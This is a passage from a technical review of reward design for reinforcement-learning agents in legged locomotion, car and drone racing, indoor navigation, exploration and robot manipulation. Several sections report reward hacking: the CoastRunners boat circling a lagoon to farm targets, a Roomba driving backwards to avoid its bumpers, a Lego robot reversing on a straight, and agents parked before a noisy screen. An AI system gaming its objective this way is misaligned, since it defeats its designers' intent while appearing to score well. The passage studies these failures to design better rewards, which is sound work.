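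Other teams kept the timing but added incentives for speed. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) uses two position rewards near the end of the episode, one precise and one more forgiving, and penalizes every step spent away from the target. *Agile But Safe* (2024) uses a similar pair of position rewards. It also rewards high speed in roughly the right direction and penalizes stalling, because its robot is supposed to arrive as fast as possible.

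Freedom to take detours is less useful if the robot can't see what to avoid. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) trains a robot to cross small traps that it can detect only by touch. Since the robot can't plan a route around them, it receives a reward throughout the episode for approaching the goal.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) combines continuous and final rewards for robots that learn from recorded movements. A reward for being close to a target position applies throughout the movement, so that the robot doesn't stall in front of an obstacle. After the recording ends, a stricter version rewards the robot for being very close to the target.

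A best-so-far reward can also supply the early guidance that an arrival reward lacks. In *Whole-Body End-Effector Pose Tracking*, Portela, Cramariuc and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to move its gripper to a new position and orientation every four seconds. The main reward applies only in the last two seconds, because a continuous one could encourage the arm to take a shortcut through the robot's own body. Throughout the four seconds, the robot also earns reward whenever the gripper gets closer to its target than it has been so far, in proportion to the improvement. The robot loses no reward if the arm first has to swing away from the target to get around the body, and it earns none for covering the same ground on the way back. On the real robot, the gripper's average error was 2.64 centimetres in position and 3.64 degrees in orientation.

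## Racing: progress along a course

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, so it added the game to an internal benchmark for training agents. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

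The loop worked because the targets reappeared and the boat could hit them without visiting the rest of the course. If each target had counted only after the boat had hit the one before it, the boat could have scored from at most three targets in the lagoon before having to move on.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, suggested three remedies besides more careful reward design. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate its attempts or share the controls. The agent could also train on many racing games and infer that the goal is usually to finish. Clark and Amodei warned that this last idea could also go wrong, since an agent used to games with small penalties for leaving the road might treat it as harmless elsewhere. Later racing research has mostly used the simpler remedy of rewarding the distance covered along the course.

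### Counting past the finish line

A race track is a loop, so the reward has to distinguish driving laps of the course, which should earn reward every lap, from driving in circles on one stretch of it, which should earn nothing. Neither displacement nor distance travelled can do this, because displacement is zero in both cases and distance travelled is positive in both.

The usual solution is to measure the car's position along the centre line of the track. A program finds the point on the centre line nearest to the car and looks up how far that point is from the start. On a 4,000-metre track, the reading climbs from 0 to 4,000 during a lap and drops back to 0 at the finish line. When the car moves from 3,990 to 10, it has advanced 20 metres, but subtracting the old reading from the new one gives −3,980. Over a whole lap, these differences add up to zero, the same as for a parked car.

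To correct this, the program can treat any drop of more than half the track length as a forward crossing of the line and add 4,000. It also has to subtract 4,000 when the reading jumps up by more than half the track. Without the second correction, a car that reverses over the line from 10 to 3,990 earns 3,980 points. Driving forward to 10 again earns another 20, so the car can earn as much by going back and forth over the line as by completing a lap. With both corrections, a lap earns 4,000, a lap in the wrong direction loses 4,000, and any loop that doesn't go round the course earns zero.

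A separate bonus for completing a lap can go wrong in the same way. If the car receives it for every forward crossing of the line, it can earn the bonus every few seconds by driving back and forth across the line. Requiring the car to pass checkpoints in order prevents this.

In terms of potential-based shaping, the potential Φ is the total distance the car has covered along the course, including previous laps. Φ depends on more than the car's position, because each lap returns the car to the same place but adds 4,000 metres to Φ. The reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor γ.

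Leaving the discount factor γ out of the progress term can distort a task when progress is an extra reward, but in racing, progress is the task. If γ were included, a parked car would earn as much as one that raced, so leaving it out is what rewards the car for getting further sooner.

### Metres in place of lap time

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward in a realistic PlayStation racing simulator. They wanted to minimise lap time, but lap time is a sparse reward that arrives only once per lap. They therefore rewarded the increase in centre-line distance at every step. The car that travels farthest along the course in a fixed time has the highest average speed, and so the shortest laps.

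Discounting makes the progress reward an inexact match for lap time. Fuchs and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for the other, with ten decisions per second in training. A reward therefore loses half its weight in less than four seconds, while even the fastest laps took 76 seconds. A higher discount factor would bring the reward closer to lap time but make it harder to tell which actions led to which rewards.

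The short horizon weakens the incentive to brake before a bend, because braking reduces progress now and helps only later. When progress was the only reward, the trained cars scraped along the walls instead of braking for sharp bends. Fuchs and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, the car either kept scraping along the walls or braked fully and stood still.

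The fixed penalty was the same for brushing a wall slowly as for hitting it at full speed, so the only safe choice for an agent early in training was to stop. A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed worked because halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the car can learn to slow down without stopping.

The table compares the trained cars with human players who had entered online competitions under the same conditions.

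| Car and track | Trained car | Fastest human | Median human | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi TT Cup, first track | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 1:22.300 | 52,303 |
| Mazda Demio, first track | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 1:47.259 | 28,083 |
| Audi TT Cup, second track | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 2:13.980 | 52,335 |

The cars also learned, without demonstrations, to enter a bend on the outside, cut to the inside and leave on the outside, as good human drivers do. This line follows from the reward, which measures distance along the centre line but does not require the car to stay near it.

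Some of the agent's advantage over humans may come from its reaction time of about 4 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for a person. With an extra delay of 50 milliseconds, it lost 0.3 seconds per lap on the first track, which would have put it behind the fastest human but still in the top ten. With 100 milliseconds, it lost 1.4 seconds. Retraining the agent with the delay might have recovered some of the loss, but Fuchs and colleagues didn't do this.

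### Cutting corners and using walls

Measuring progress along the centre line rewards driving on the inside of a bend. If the centre line has a radius of 50 metres, a car 10 metres inside it gains 50 metres of progress for every 40 metres it drives. This is normal racing as long as the car stays on the track. Driving across the grass can save far more distance, because the car's nearest point on the centre line may jump from one side of a hairpin to the other.

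Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, penalize shortcuts off the track. Their off-course penalty is proportional to the time the car spends with at least three tyres outside the track, multiplied by its speed, so it grows with the distance driven off the course. A second penalty of the same form applies to contact with walls, which a car could otherwise use to change direction quickly.

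Suppose a shortcut crosses 30 metres of grass and saves 100 metres of track. At a constant speed, the car can use the time it saves to cover another 100 metres of the course. With 1 point per metre of progress and no discounting, the shortcut lowers the car's total reward only if the penalty is more than about 3.3 points per metre of grass. A tighter hairpin may need a larger penalty, because each metre of grass there can save more track.

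With these penalties, the agent learned to drive from a 64 × 64 pixel camera image and measurements from the car. Vasco and colleagues tested it for 500 laps on each of three tracks and compared its lap times with the records of more than 130,000 human players per track. It beat the fastest human time on 94.0% of laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa.

### Racing rewards written by a language model

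Racing against other cars requires more reward terms. GT Sophy, a Sony AI agent that has beaten top human players, receives a progress reward and penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls, colliding with other cars and steering erratically. It also earns reward for overtaking nearby opponents and loses reward when they overtake it. Without that loss, the agent could earn more reward by letting a rival past and overtaking it again.

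Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether a language model could replace the experts who designed this reward. They gave it one sentence asking for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship. The procedure had four rounds:

1. The language model wrote ten reward functions, and a filter selected five.
2. A separate agent trained on each of the five.
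3. A model that reads images and text compared the agents in pairs and picked the best.
4. A person described what that agent did well or badly, and the language model revised its reward.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times. They tested the final agents in four-lap races, starting them in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Three of the ten agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. The best ended an average of 243 metres behind the leading car, compared with 318 metres for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert.

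Some racing agents also took illegal shortcuts off the track, so Ma and colleagues gave last place to any agent that spent too long off the course or in contact with other cars. All ten final agents stayed within the limits when a person provided the comments, but only three of ten did when a language model provided them.

All 200 reward functions in the analysis included forward progress, but only 15.5% had a bonus for crossing the finish line. This is weak evidence that progress is the best choice, because the language model has probably learned what racing researchers usually do, and the functions were less varied than one would expect from a set of 200. After Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights, nearly all correlated almost perfectly with the best one.

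### Drones and the next gate

A drone race has no track surface, only gates that each drone has to fly through in order. The usual progress reward is the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate:

r = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

A drone that circles between two gates gains and loses the same distance, so it earns no net reward. When it passes a gate, the next one becomes the target, and flying back through the old gate earns no further reward. The gates have a fixed order, unlike the targets in CoastRunners.

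A progress reward can penalise a drone for passing a gate correctly when the target changes to the next gate. Suppose the drone passes the centre of a gate and the next gate is 6 metres away. If the program subtracts the distance to the new gate from the distance to the old one, the drone loses about 6 points. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) avoids this by measuring both distances to the same gate before changing the target.

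With this rule, wide or winding paths can't earn extra reward. A drone that passes a gate half a metre off-centre earns half a point less on the way to that gate, because it never reaches the centre. It then starts at most half a metre further from the next gate, so it can gain back at most half a point. Over repeated laps, the average reward per lap can't exceed the total distance between successive gate centres. The drone can earn more per second only by completing laps faster.

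This depends on a proper test for passing a gate. If the target changed whenever the drone crossed the plane of the gate, even far outside the opening, the drone could fly around the gates and lose little reward. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues require the drone to cross through the opening, in the right direction and in the right order, and they penalize a missed gate. In training, they accept crossings only through an opening smaller than the one the policy observes, which leaves some margin for error on a real drone.

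Other teams use the same basic reward but add different things to it. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) trains one policy to fly two different drones. *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) and *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) train drones to race from camera images. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trains two versions of a policy meant to fly tracks it has never seen, one with exact positions and the other with a camera.

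| Work | Points per metre closer | Passing a gate | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferede and colleagues | 1 | None | −10 for hitting the ground or leaving the area; a missed gate ends the episode |
| Romero and colleagues | 1 | 10 | −4 for a collision |
| Verraest and colleagues | 5 | Up to 30, highest at the centre | Episode ends, with no penalty |
| Green and colleagues, exact positions | 1 | Up to 1, highest at the centre | −4 for a crash |
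| Green and colleagues, camera | Up to 0.8 | Up to 4, highest at the centre | −4 for a crash |

All of these rewards also penalize fast rotation.

Verraest and colleagues found that a penalty for hitting a gate made learning harder and brought no benefit. A good pilot already loses a lot of future reward when a crash ends the episode. A drone that approaches its gates at 10 metres per second earns about 0.56 points per step at their 90 decisions per second. With their discount factor of 0.997, continuing to fly is worth about 185 points, even without the gate bonuses. A beginner has much less future reward to lose, so crashing is a smaller penalty while it learns.

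In the camera version, Green and colleagues multiply forward progress by a number between 0 and 1 that is highest when the camera points straight through the gate, but they don't reduce the penalty for moving away. If this number is 0.7, the drone gains 0.8 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.12 points by advancing 2 metres and loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points by retreating the same distance. A loop therefore loses reward, whereas in the bicycle task it gained reward because retreating wasn't penalised. The camera term may not be necessary, since the drones in *SkyDreamer* and *Dream to Fly* learned to look towards the gates without one.

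Rewarding progress in metres makes a long track worth more per lap than a short one, so a good score on one track may be a poor one on another. Green and colleagues train on many tracks at once and replace each track when the policy has stopped learning from it. Their program checks whether the reward on each track has stopped changing, because a fixed threshold would not suit every track. Given exact positions, the final policy succeeded on 69.8% of unseen tracks, compared with 2.4% for the best earlier method.

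Progress rewards don't guarantee the fastest possible lap. Ferede and colleagues calculated a theoretical best time of 1.07 seconds for their larger drone on a small figure-eight track. Their fastest trained policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 seconds in real flight. Imperfect training and the penalty for rotation could both contribute to the gap, so it's unclear how much the progress reward contributes.

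### A bonus for speed

Since a race is about speed, it seems natural to reward speed as well. Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, does this in the racing task of a drone simulator. The drone has to fly twice round a course of six gates within 30 seconds. Its reward is

r = 20 for each gate passed + 2 × speed − 0.05 × distance to the next gate

The speed is the drone's speed in any direction. Tayal includes the bonus in the reward for each step and doesn't multiply it by the length of the step. As written, the drone receives it at every step, or 48 times per second at the simulator's usual setting.

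An episode of 30 seconds has 1,440 steps. A drone that circles at 1 metre per second and stays about 2 metres from the next gate earns 2,880 points for speed and loses 144 for distance, for a total of 2,736. Passing all twelve gates earns 240. Each metre of flight in any direction earns 96 points for speed, and each gate earns 20, about as much as 21 centimetres of flight.

A racing drone also receives the speed bonus, so a circling drone doesn't necessarily earn more. If both drones fly at the same speed for the full 30 seconds and stay equally close to their next gates, the racer earns 240 points more. But the racer has to turn through gates, and it loses this advantage if turning lowers its average speed by more than about 0.08 metres per second.

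Circling has a much larger advantage if the episode ends when the drone finishes. As in the earlier comparison of looping and finishing, the drone then stops collecting reward for speed. At 2 metres per second, a drone that finishes in 12 seconds earns 2,304 points for speed and 240 for gates, while one that circles until time runs out earns 5,760 before the distance penalty.

Multiplying the bonus by the length of a time step would reduce it to 2 points per metre. Circling at 1 metre per second would then earn 60 points for speed, less than the 144 it loses for distance. Rewarding only the part of the velocity that points towards the next gate would be a more reliable fix. This part, multiplied by the length of a time step, is approximately the standard progress reward. Tayal presents the task as a template and reports no racing results, so whether a trained drone would circle is unknown.

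### Rewarding the win

A drone leading a race may do better to block its rival than to fly faster, and one whose rival has crashed can slow down. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) argue in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* that a progress reward discourages such tactics and also makes it harder to fly round obstacles. They removed that reward and trained two drones against each other.

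In their version, a drone earns 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead and 5 for passing it while behind. Completing a lap in the lead earns another 50. The drone loses points for crashing and for commanding fast rotation, but gets no reward for speed or for getting closer to a gate.

On Pasumarti and colleagues' six-gate track, a drone that leads throughout a lap earns 110 points before penalties, and one that trails throughout earns 30. The trailing drone can therefore earn reward without winning. The reward measures progress in steps of one gate, although the researchers describe it as a reward for winning. It has the same protection against loops as the other drone rewards, because the drone must pass the gates in order.

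They compared this method with three others: training one drone alone with a progress reward, training one alone with the sparse reward, and training two together with rewards for progress and overtaking. The overtaking reward is the change in a drone's lead over its opponent, so falling back and overtaking again earns nothing. It applies while the opponent is no more than 5 metres behind or 10 metres ahead.

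Pasumarti and colleagues report that training drones against an opponent with the sparse reward outperformed the progress-based methods, especially on tracks with obstacles. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block, although the reward didn't explicitly include any of these behaviors. Their policies also worked more reliably on real 32-gram drones than policies trained alone with a progress reward. That comparison changes both the reward and the presence of an opponent, so by itself it doesn't show which one made the difference.

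The obstacles were a particularly hard test for the progress reward because Pasumarti and colleagues placed them so that a drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. Verraest and colleagues point out that every path to a gate earns the same total progress reward. This is true without discounting, and discounting changes the total only a little. At their γ of 0.997, a drone that moves back 1 metre and regains it 30 steps later loses the equivalent of less than 9 centimetres of progress. The detour can therefore still be the best policy, but to discover it, an untrained drone has to accept an immediate loss, which it never recovers if it crashes into the obstacle.

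The difficulty comes from measuring distance in a straight line, as in the earlier lava experiment. A drone reward could instead use the remaining distance along a route that avoids the obstacles, much as racing rewards use distance along the track's centre line. Pasumarti and colleagues didn't include such a reward in their comparisons, so their results are evidence against straight-line progress more than against progress rewards in general.

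## Navigation: distance to the goal and the urge to keep moving

A race track gives a program a course along which to measure progress. A robot exploring a building has no such course, and the simplest thing to reward is motion. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, did this with Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres wide. They put it in a corridor that formed a closed loop, about 80 by 50 centimetres on the outside, where it was supposed to explore without hitting the walls. They wanted a score that the robot could work out from its own wheels and sensors in any environment, so the score couldn't depend on a map or on outside tracking. For each movement it was

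fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the two wheels, counting forward and backward rotation alike, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three range from 0 to 1.

The controllers were small neural networks trained with a genetic algorithm, which copies the networks that score best and alters the copies at random. Each generation had 80 networks, and each network drove the robot for 80 actions lasting 0.3 seconds each.

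Because the factors multiply, a robot that fails completely on one of them scores zero. If the score were a sum, a robot parked away from the walls would get 2 out of 3. The table shows the effect of the straightness factor when no wall is in range, assuming the wheels are 5 centimetres apart.

| Behavior | V | Δv | Score without straightness | Score with straightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
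| Circle with a radius of 25 cm | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Circle with a radius of 10 cm | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Spinning on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spinning at 44% of full speed | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Without the straightness factor, spinning on the spot scores as well as driving straight, and it is safer because a spinning robot never gets closer to a wall. The square root makes the factor strict, so a Δv of only 0.01 lowers the score by 10%. A wide circle still scores fairly well, because the formula doesn't measure whether the robot has gone anywhere.

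The corridor compensated for this because it was only 8 to 12 centimetres wide, which left no room for a wide circle. In the first generations, the best robots moved at about 2 millimetres per second, and most of the others spun on the spot. By about the 50th generation, the best ones drove smoothly round the whole loop without touching the walls. They never went faster than 48 millimetres per second, although the motors could reach 80. At 80, the robot would have moved 24 millimetres between sensor readings, and in the narrowest parts it had only about 12 millimetres to spare on each side.

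A robot that drove back and forth along one straight stretch should have scored at least as well under the formula as one that drove round the circuit, since it would have had no corners to turn. Khepera probably couldn't do this well because it had six sensors at the front and only two at the back. Floreano and Mondada report that robots driving backwards tended to get stuck in corners or miss a wall at their side.

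*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases where a system satisfied its objective as written but not as intended, includes an anecdote from a Twitter user who trained a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

### The Lego robot that reversed

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran Sarsa, a learning algorithm closely related to Q-learning, on board a Lego robot. According to the entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. It learned to go back along the straight section before a curve by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round the curve as intended.

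The robot had no reverse action, but it could move backwards by turning one way and then the other. This probably worked because each turn ran one wheel backwards. With wheels 12 centimetres apart, a 10-degree turn made by reversing one wheel moves the robot's centre back about 1 centimetre. The opposite turn moves it back another centimetre and restores the original heading.

The robot had no incentive to attempt the curve. If staying on the track earns 1 point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, driving back and forth on the straight section forever yields a discounted return of 100. A robot with a 5% chance of losing the track on the curve can expect at most about 95 from trying it. If the reward had been the distance covered along the track minus the distance reversed, driving back and forth would have earned nothing.

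### The way out of a U-shaped wall

When a robot has a known destination, the obvious measure of progress is the remaining distance. Straight-line distance is the easiest to compute, but in a building, reducing it can mean moving the wrong way.

Suppose a U-shaped wall surrounds a robot on three sides. The closed end is 6 metres wide and each arm is 4 metres long. The robot stands against the middle of the closed end, and its goal is 4 metres away on the other side. To reach it, the robot must walk 5 metres diagonally to the tip of an arm, 4 metres along the outside of the arm, and 5 metres diagonally to the goal. In the table, the robot gains 1 point for each metre its distance to the goal falls and loses 1 point for each metre it rises.

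| Position | Straight-line distance | Reward since last position | Walkable distance | Reward since last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed end of the U | 4 m | | 14 m | |
| Tip of the arm | 8.5 m | −4.5 | 9 m | +5 |
| Outer corner | 5 m | +3.5 | 5 m | +4 |
| Goal | 0 m | +5 | 0 m | +5 |
| **Total** | | **+4** | | **+14** |

When the reward is based on straight-line distance, the robot loses 4.5 points on the only way out and is still 1 point down at the outer corner. The whole detour earns 4 points, more than the 0 for standing at the wall, so it is the best policy when γ = 1. If the robot moves 0.25 metres per step, the detour is still worth about 1.7 points at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about −1.5, so the robot does better to stay at the wall unless arriving earns a bonus of about 25 points. An untrained robot may also never discover the detour, as with the drones that had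 to fly round obstacles.

When the reward is based on walkable distance to the goal, every step along the route earns reward. The size of this advantage depends on the layout, and it was large in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task.

Computing walkable distance requires a map of the floor. A simulator has one and can use it to calculate rewards without showing it to the agent. After training, the agent no longer needs rewards, so it can work in unmapped buildings. But a robot that learns in an unmapped building has no map for calculating these rewards. Walkable distance can also change while the robot stands still, for instance when somebody shuts a door. The program then has to use the same map to measure the distance before and after a step, or the robot loses reward for something it didn't do.

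*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended walkable distance as the standard measure of how close an agent is to its goal. Dividing it by the straight-line distance also shows how hard a route is. The ratio is 3.5 for the U-shaped wall and close to 1 for a route across an empty room.

### The reward in Habitat

Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, used walkable distance to train agents in a simulator built from 3D scans of real buildings. In their task, called point-goal navigation, the agent starts at a random place in a building it has never seen and has to reach a point given by its coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. An episode succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop within 0.2 metres of the goal, and it fails after 500 actions.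 The reward at each step is

r = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ − 0.01, plus 10 on reaching the goal

where dₜ is the walkable distance after step t. An agent that escapes from the U-shaped wall by the shortest route earns 14 points for progress and 10 for arriving, and loses about 0.9 for some 90 moves and turns. An agent that turns on the spot gains nothing and loses 0.36 per full rotation. If it walks 1 metre the wrong way, turns round, comes back and turns round again, it loses 0.44. The charge per step therefore discourages wasted motion without making any useful step unprofitable, since a step straight along the route still earns 0.24.

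Many routes in ordinary buildings are too easy to test navigation. When Savva and colleagues generated routes in the Gibson set of scanned buildings, 37% had a walkable distance less than 1.1 times the straight-line distance. They discarded most of these, which reduced the share to 10%, and found that scores looked inflated without this filter. Route length also affects difficulty. *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM* (2020) includes a harder test set in which every goal is more than 10 metres away and the average is 13.48 metres, about twice the usual distance.

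### Success weighted by path length

An agent that wanders through every room may reach the goal in the end, so a success rate alone says little about how well it navigates. Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure that also takes account of the distance travelled. For one episode, success weighted by path length (SPL) is

SPL = S × l / max(p, l)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the agent's own path. The overall score is the average over all episodes. An agent that gets out of the U in 14 metres scores 1, one that takes 20 metres scores 0.7, and one that stops half a metre short of the goal scores 0.

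An activity-based reward would add path length to the total, but SPL (success weighted by path length) puts it in the denominator, so going round in a loop can only lower the score. SPL ignores turning, however, so an agent can rotate on the spot to look around without lowering its score. Anderson and colleagues suggest also reporting time and energy.

Even a perfect agent can't always score 1, because it can't know the shortest route without a map. Suppose it comes to two identical doors, and the goal is 10 metres from its starting point through one of them. If it picks the wrong door, it walks 3 metres to a dead end and 3 metres back, so it travels 16 metres in total and scores 0.625. No strategy can average more than about 0.81 here. *DD-PPO* (2019) calls the measure "highly punitive" for this reason, and Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in unfamiliar buildings.

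Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes. The table gives this efficiency for the Gibson results of Savva and colleagues. The goal follower is a program that turns towards the goal and walks. The mapping program uses a classic robotics method to build a map and locate the robot on it. The other four agents each learned from 75 million steps.

| Agent | Success | SPL | Efficiency when successful |
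|---|---|---|---|
| Goal follower | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no camera | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Trained, color camera | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Trained, color and depth | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Trained, depth sensor | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mapping program | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The goal follower shows how well a robot can navigate using only straight-line distance. Its successful routes were nearly perfect, but it reached the goal in less than a quarter of the episodes, even though the simulator let it slide along walls. In Matterport3D, a set of larger buildings, it succeeded in only 12% of episodes. The agent without a camera was given its position and followed the walls, so it took much longer routes. All the trained agents had the same reward, so these results don't show how well an agent would do if its reward used straight-line distance instead. Such an agent could still learn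 some detours, which the goal follower never attempts.

*DD-PPO* replaces the fixed bonus for arriving with 2.5 × SPL and keeps the progress reward and the penalty of 0.01 per step. On a 14-metre route, one unnecessary metre reduces the final bonus by about 0.17 points, about four times the total step penalty for that metre.

Agents soon scored far above 0.5. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that the winner of the first Habitat challenge, in 2019, reached an SPL of 0.948 with color and depth cameras. Savva and colleagues had already planned a harder version, in which the agent would learn the goal's position only at the start and its movements and sensors would be noisy. On this version, the 2020 winner scored only 0.21. The 2021 winner succeeded in 96% of episodes and scored 0.74, close to the 0.76 that an agent with perfect position sensors could reach. The organizers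 then retired the task.

### Partial credit for getting closer

SPL gives the same zero to an agent that stops just outside the target as to one that never leaves its starting point. A variant called SoftSPL, which *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses alongside SPL, replaces success with net progress:

SoftSPL = (1 − d_T / d₀) × l / max(p, l)

Here d₀ is the distance to the goal at the start and d_T is the distance at the end. The first factor is the progress measure from the light-bulb task. An agent that follows the 14-metre route but stops half a metre early gets about 0.96, and one that stops halfway gets 0.5.

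Comparing SPL with SoftSPL helps to identify why an agent fails. In the harder version of the task, the agent has to estimate its position, and it may navigate well but stop in the wrong place because its estimate has drifted. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) therefore treats SPL as a measure of how well the agent estimates its position and SoftSPL as a measure of how well it navigates.

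If an agent ends up further from the goal than it started, the formula as written gives it a higher score for taking a longer path. Suppose the shortest route is 10 metres and the agent finishes 15 metres from the goal, so its progress is −0.5. It scores −0.5 after a 10-metre path but −0.1 after a 50-metre path. Counting negative progress as zero fixes this.

### Exploring without a goal

A robot looking for lost keys doesn't know the distance to them, so neither distance can guide it. Designers usually reward it for finding something new, and the result depends on what they count as new.

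A novelty bonus rewards unfamiliar observations. One version counts how often the agent has seen each observation and gives a reward of 1/√n on the nth occasion. The reward is 1 for the first sight of a room and 0.1 for the hundredth, so the agent soon gains little by revisiting. Another version trains a second network to predict what the camera will show next and gives the agent a larger reward when the prediction error is larger. This version is useful when there are too many possible images to count.

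Both versions fail in front of a screen that shows random images. Every image is new, so its count never rises above 1, and no network can predict the next image, so the prediction error never falls. The agent can stand still and collect the bonus for as long as the screen stays on. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, but traffic outside a window or leaves moving in the wind could have the same effect. With a bonus of only 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, watching forever earns a discounted return of 10, as much as the reward for success in Habitat.

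A coverage bonus rewards the agent for the floor area that it sees or visits for the first time. At 1 point per square metre, the agent can earn at most 100 points per episode in a flat of 100 square metres. It earns nothing for looking at the screen again, because the floor around it stays the same, or for walking in circles after the first lap. As with a best-so-far reward, the agent doesn't lose reward when it goes back. No such penalty is needed, because the agent can't earn reward for the same area twice.

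The agent has to know which areas it has already covered. It earns the bonus for a room only on the first visit, so a policy that sees only the current camera image can't tell whether going in will earn anything. Giving the policy the map of covered areas solves this, as long as the map is accurate. If a robot's estimate of its own position drifts, it may record the same room in two places on the map and earn the bonus again. In simulation, the training program can avoid this by calculating the reward from the robot's true position.

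Area covered is also an imperfect proxy for finding the object of a search. An agent looking for keys gets as much reward for one glance into a 40-square-metre hall as for searching four small bedrooms, although the keys are more likely to be in a bedroom. And a useful trip may cover no new ground. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, evolved a robot that found a battery charger and returned to it periodically. A coverage bonus gives no reward for the way back to the charger, so an agent learns to make the trip only if episodes are long enough for it to explore more after recharging.

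### Rewarding learning progress

Rewarding coverage requires a map, which is unavailable in many exploration problems. Another way to address the noisy-TV problem is to keep the prediction network but reward the decrease in its error instead of the error itself. The agent then earns reward for observations that the network is learning from.

Suppose a robot can either push a door that swings predictably or watch a screen of static. The table gives invented prediction errors for five visits to each.

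| Visit | Door: error | Door: fall in error | Screen: error | Screen: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | | 1.0 | |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.0** | **0.6** | **5.0** | **0** |

A reward for error is higher for the screen than for the door, and the gap widens with every visit. A reward for learning progress is higher for the door until the network has learned how the door moves, and then it is the same for both. The door's total progress reward is the first error minus the last, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the gains in the network's knowledge add up to the overall gain, just as changes in position add up to displacement.

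The sum cancels in this way only if the agent loses reward when the error rises. Measured errors fluctuate, so the error for the static on the screen might be 1.1 on one visit and 0.9 on the next. If the program counts only decreases, the agent receives 0.2 on every second visit, or about 10 points over 100 visits. The bicycle's reward had the same fault. Counting only decreases would also let an agent gain reward by forgetting, since a network that forgets the door while learning about something else can be rewarded again for relearning it.

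Averaging over many visits reduces the fluctuations, but the reward then arrives later and is harder to connect to the actions that earned it. A difficult pattern can also look like static at first, because the error doesn't fall until the network has seen many examples, and the agent may leave before then. A regular pattern can instead keep the agent watching even when it has nothing to do with the task. For example, a robot searching for keys can earn reward for learning progress by watching a washing machine until its network can predict the whole cycle.

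## Learned estimates of progress in robot manipulation

Cars, drones and navigating robots can use a distance to measure progress, but a robot folding a towel has no such distance. One corner may be in place while the rest of the towel lies in a heap, and the hand may have to move away before it can start the next fold. A person watching could still estimate how much of the task is done. A progress model is trained to make this kind of estimate from images or text.

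Zhang and colleagues' survey sorts progress models by their inputs and outputs. The inputs describe the current situation and the goal. The situation can be shown by one camera image, a stretch of video or a pair of images to compare. The goal is usually a sentence such as "fold the towel", but it can also be a picture of the finished result or a video of the whole task. A single image is quick to process but can be ambiguous. For example, when a robot has to put several objects in a box, picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the first.

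The output can take several forms, shown here for a towel that needs three folds.

| Output | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute completion | 50% done | The number has to mean the same thing in every attempt |
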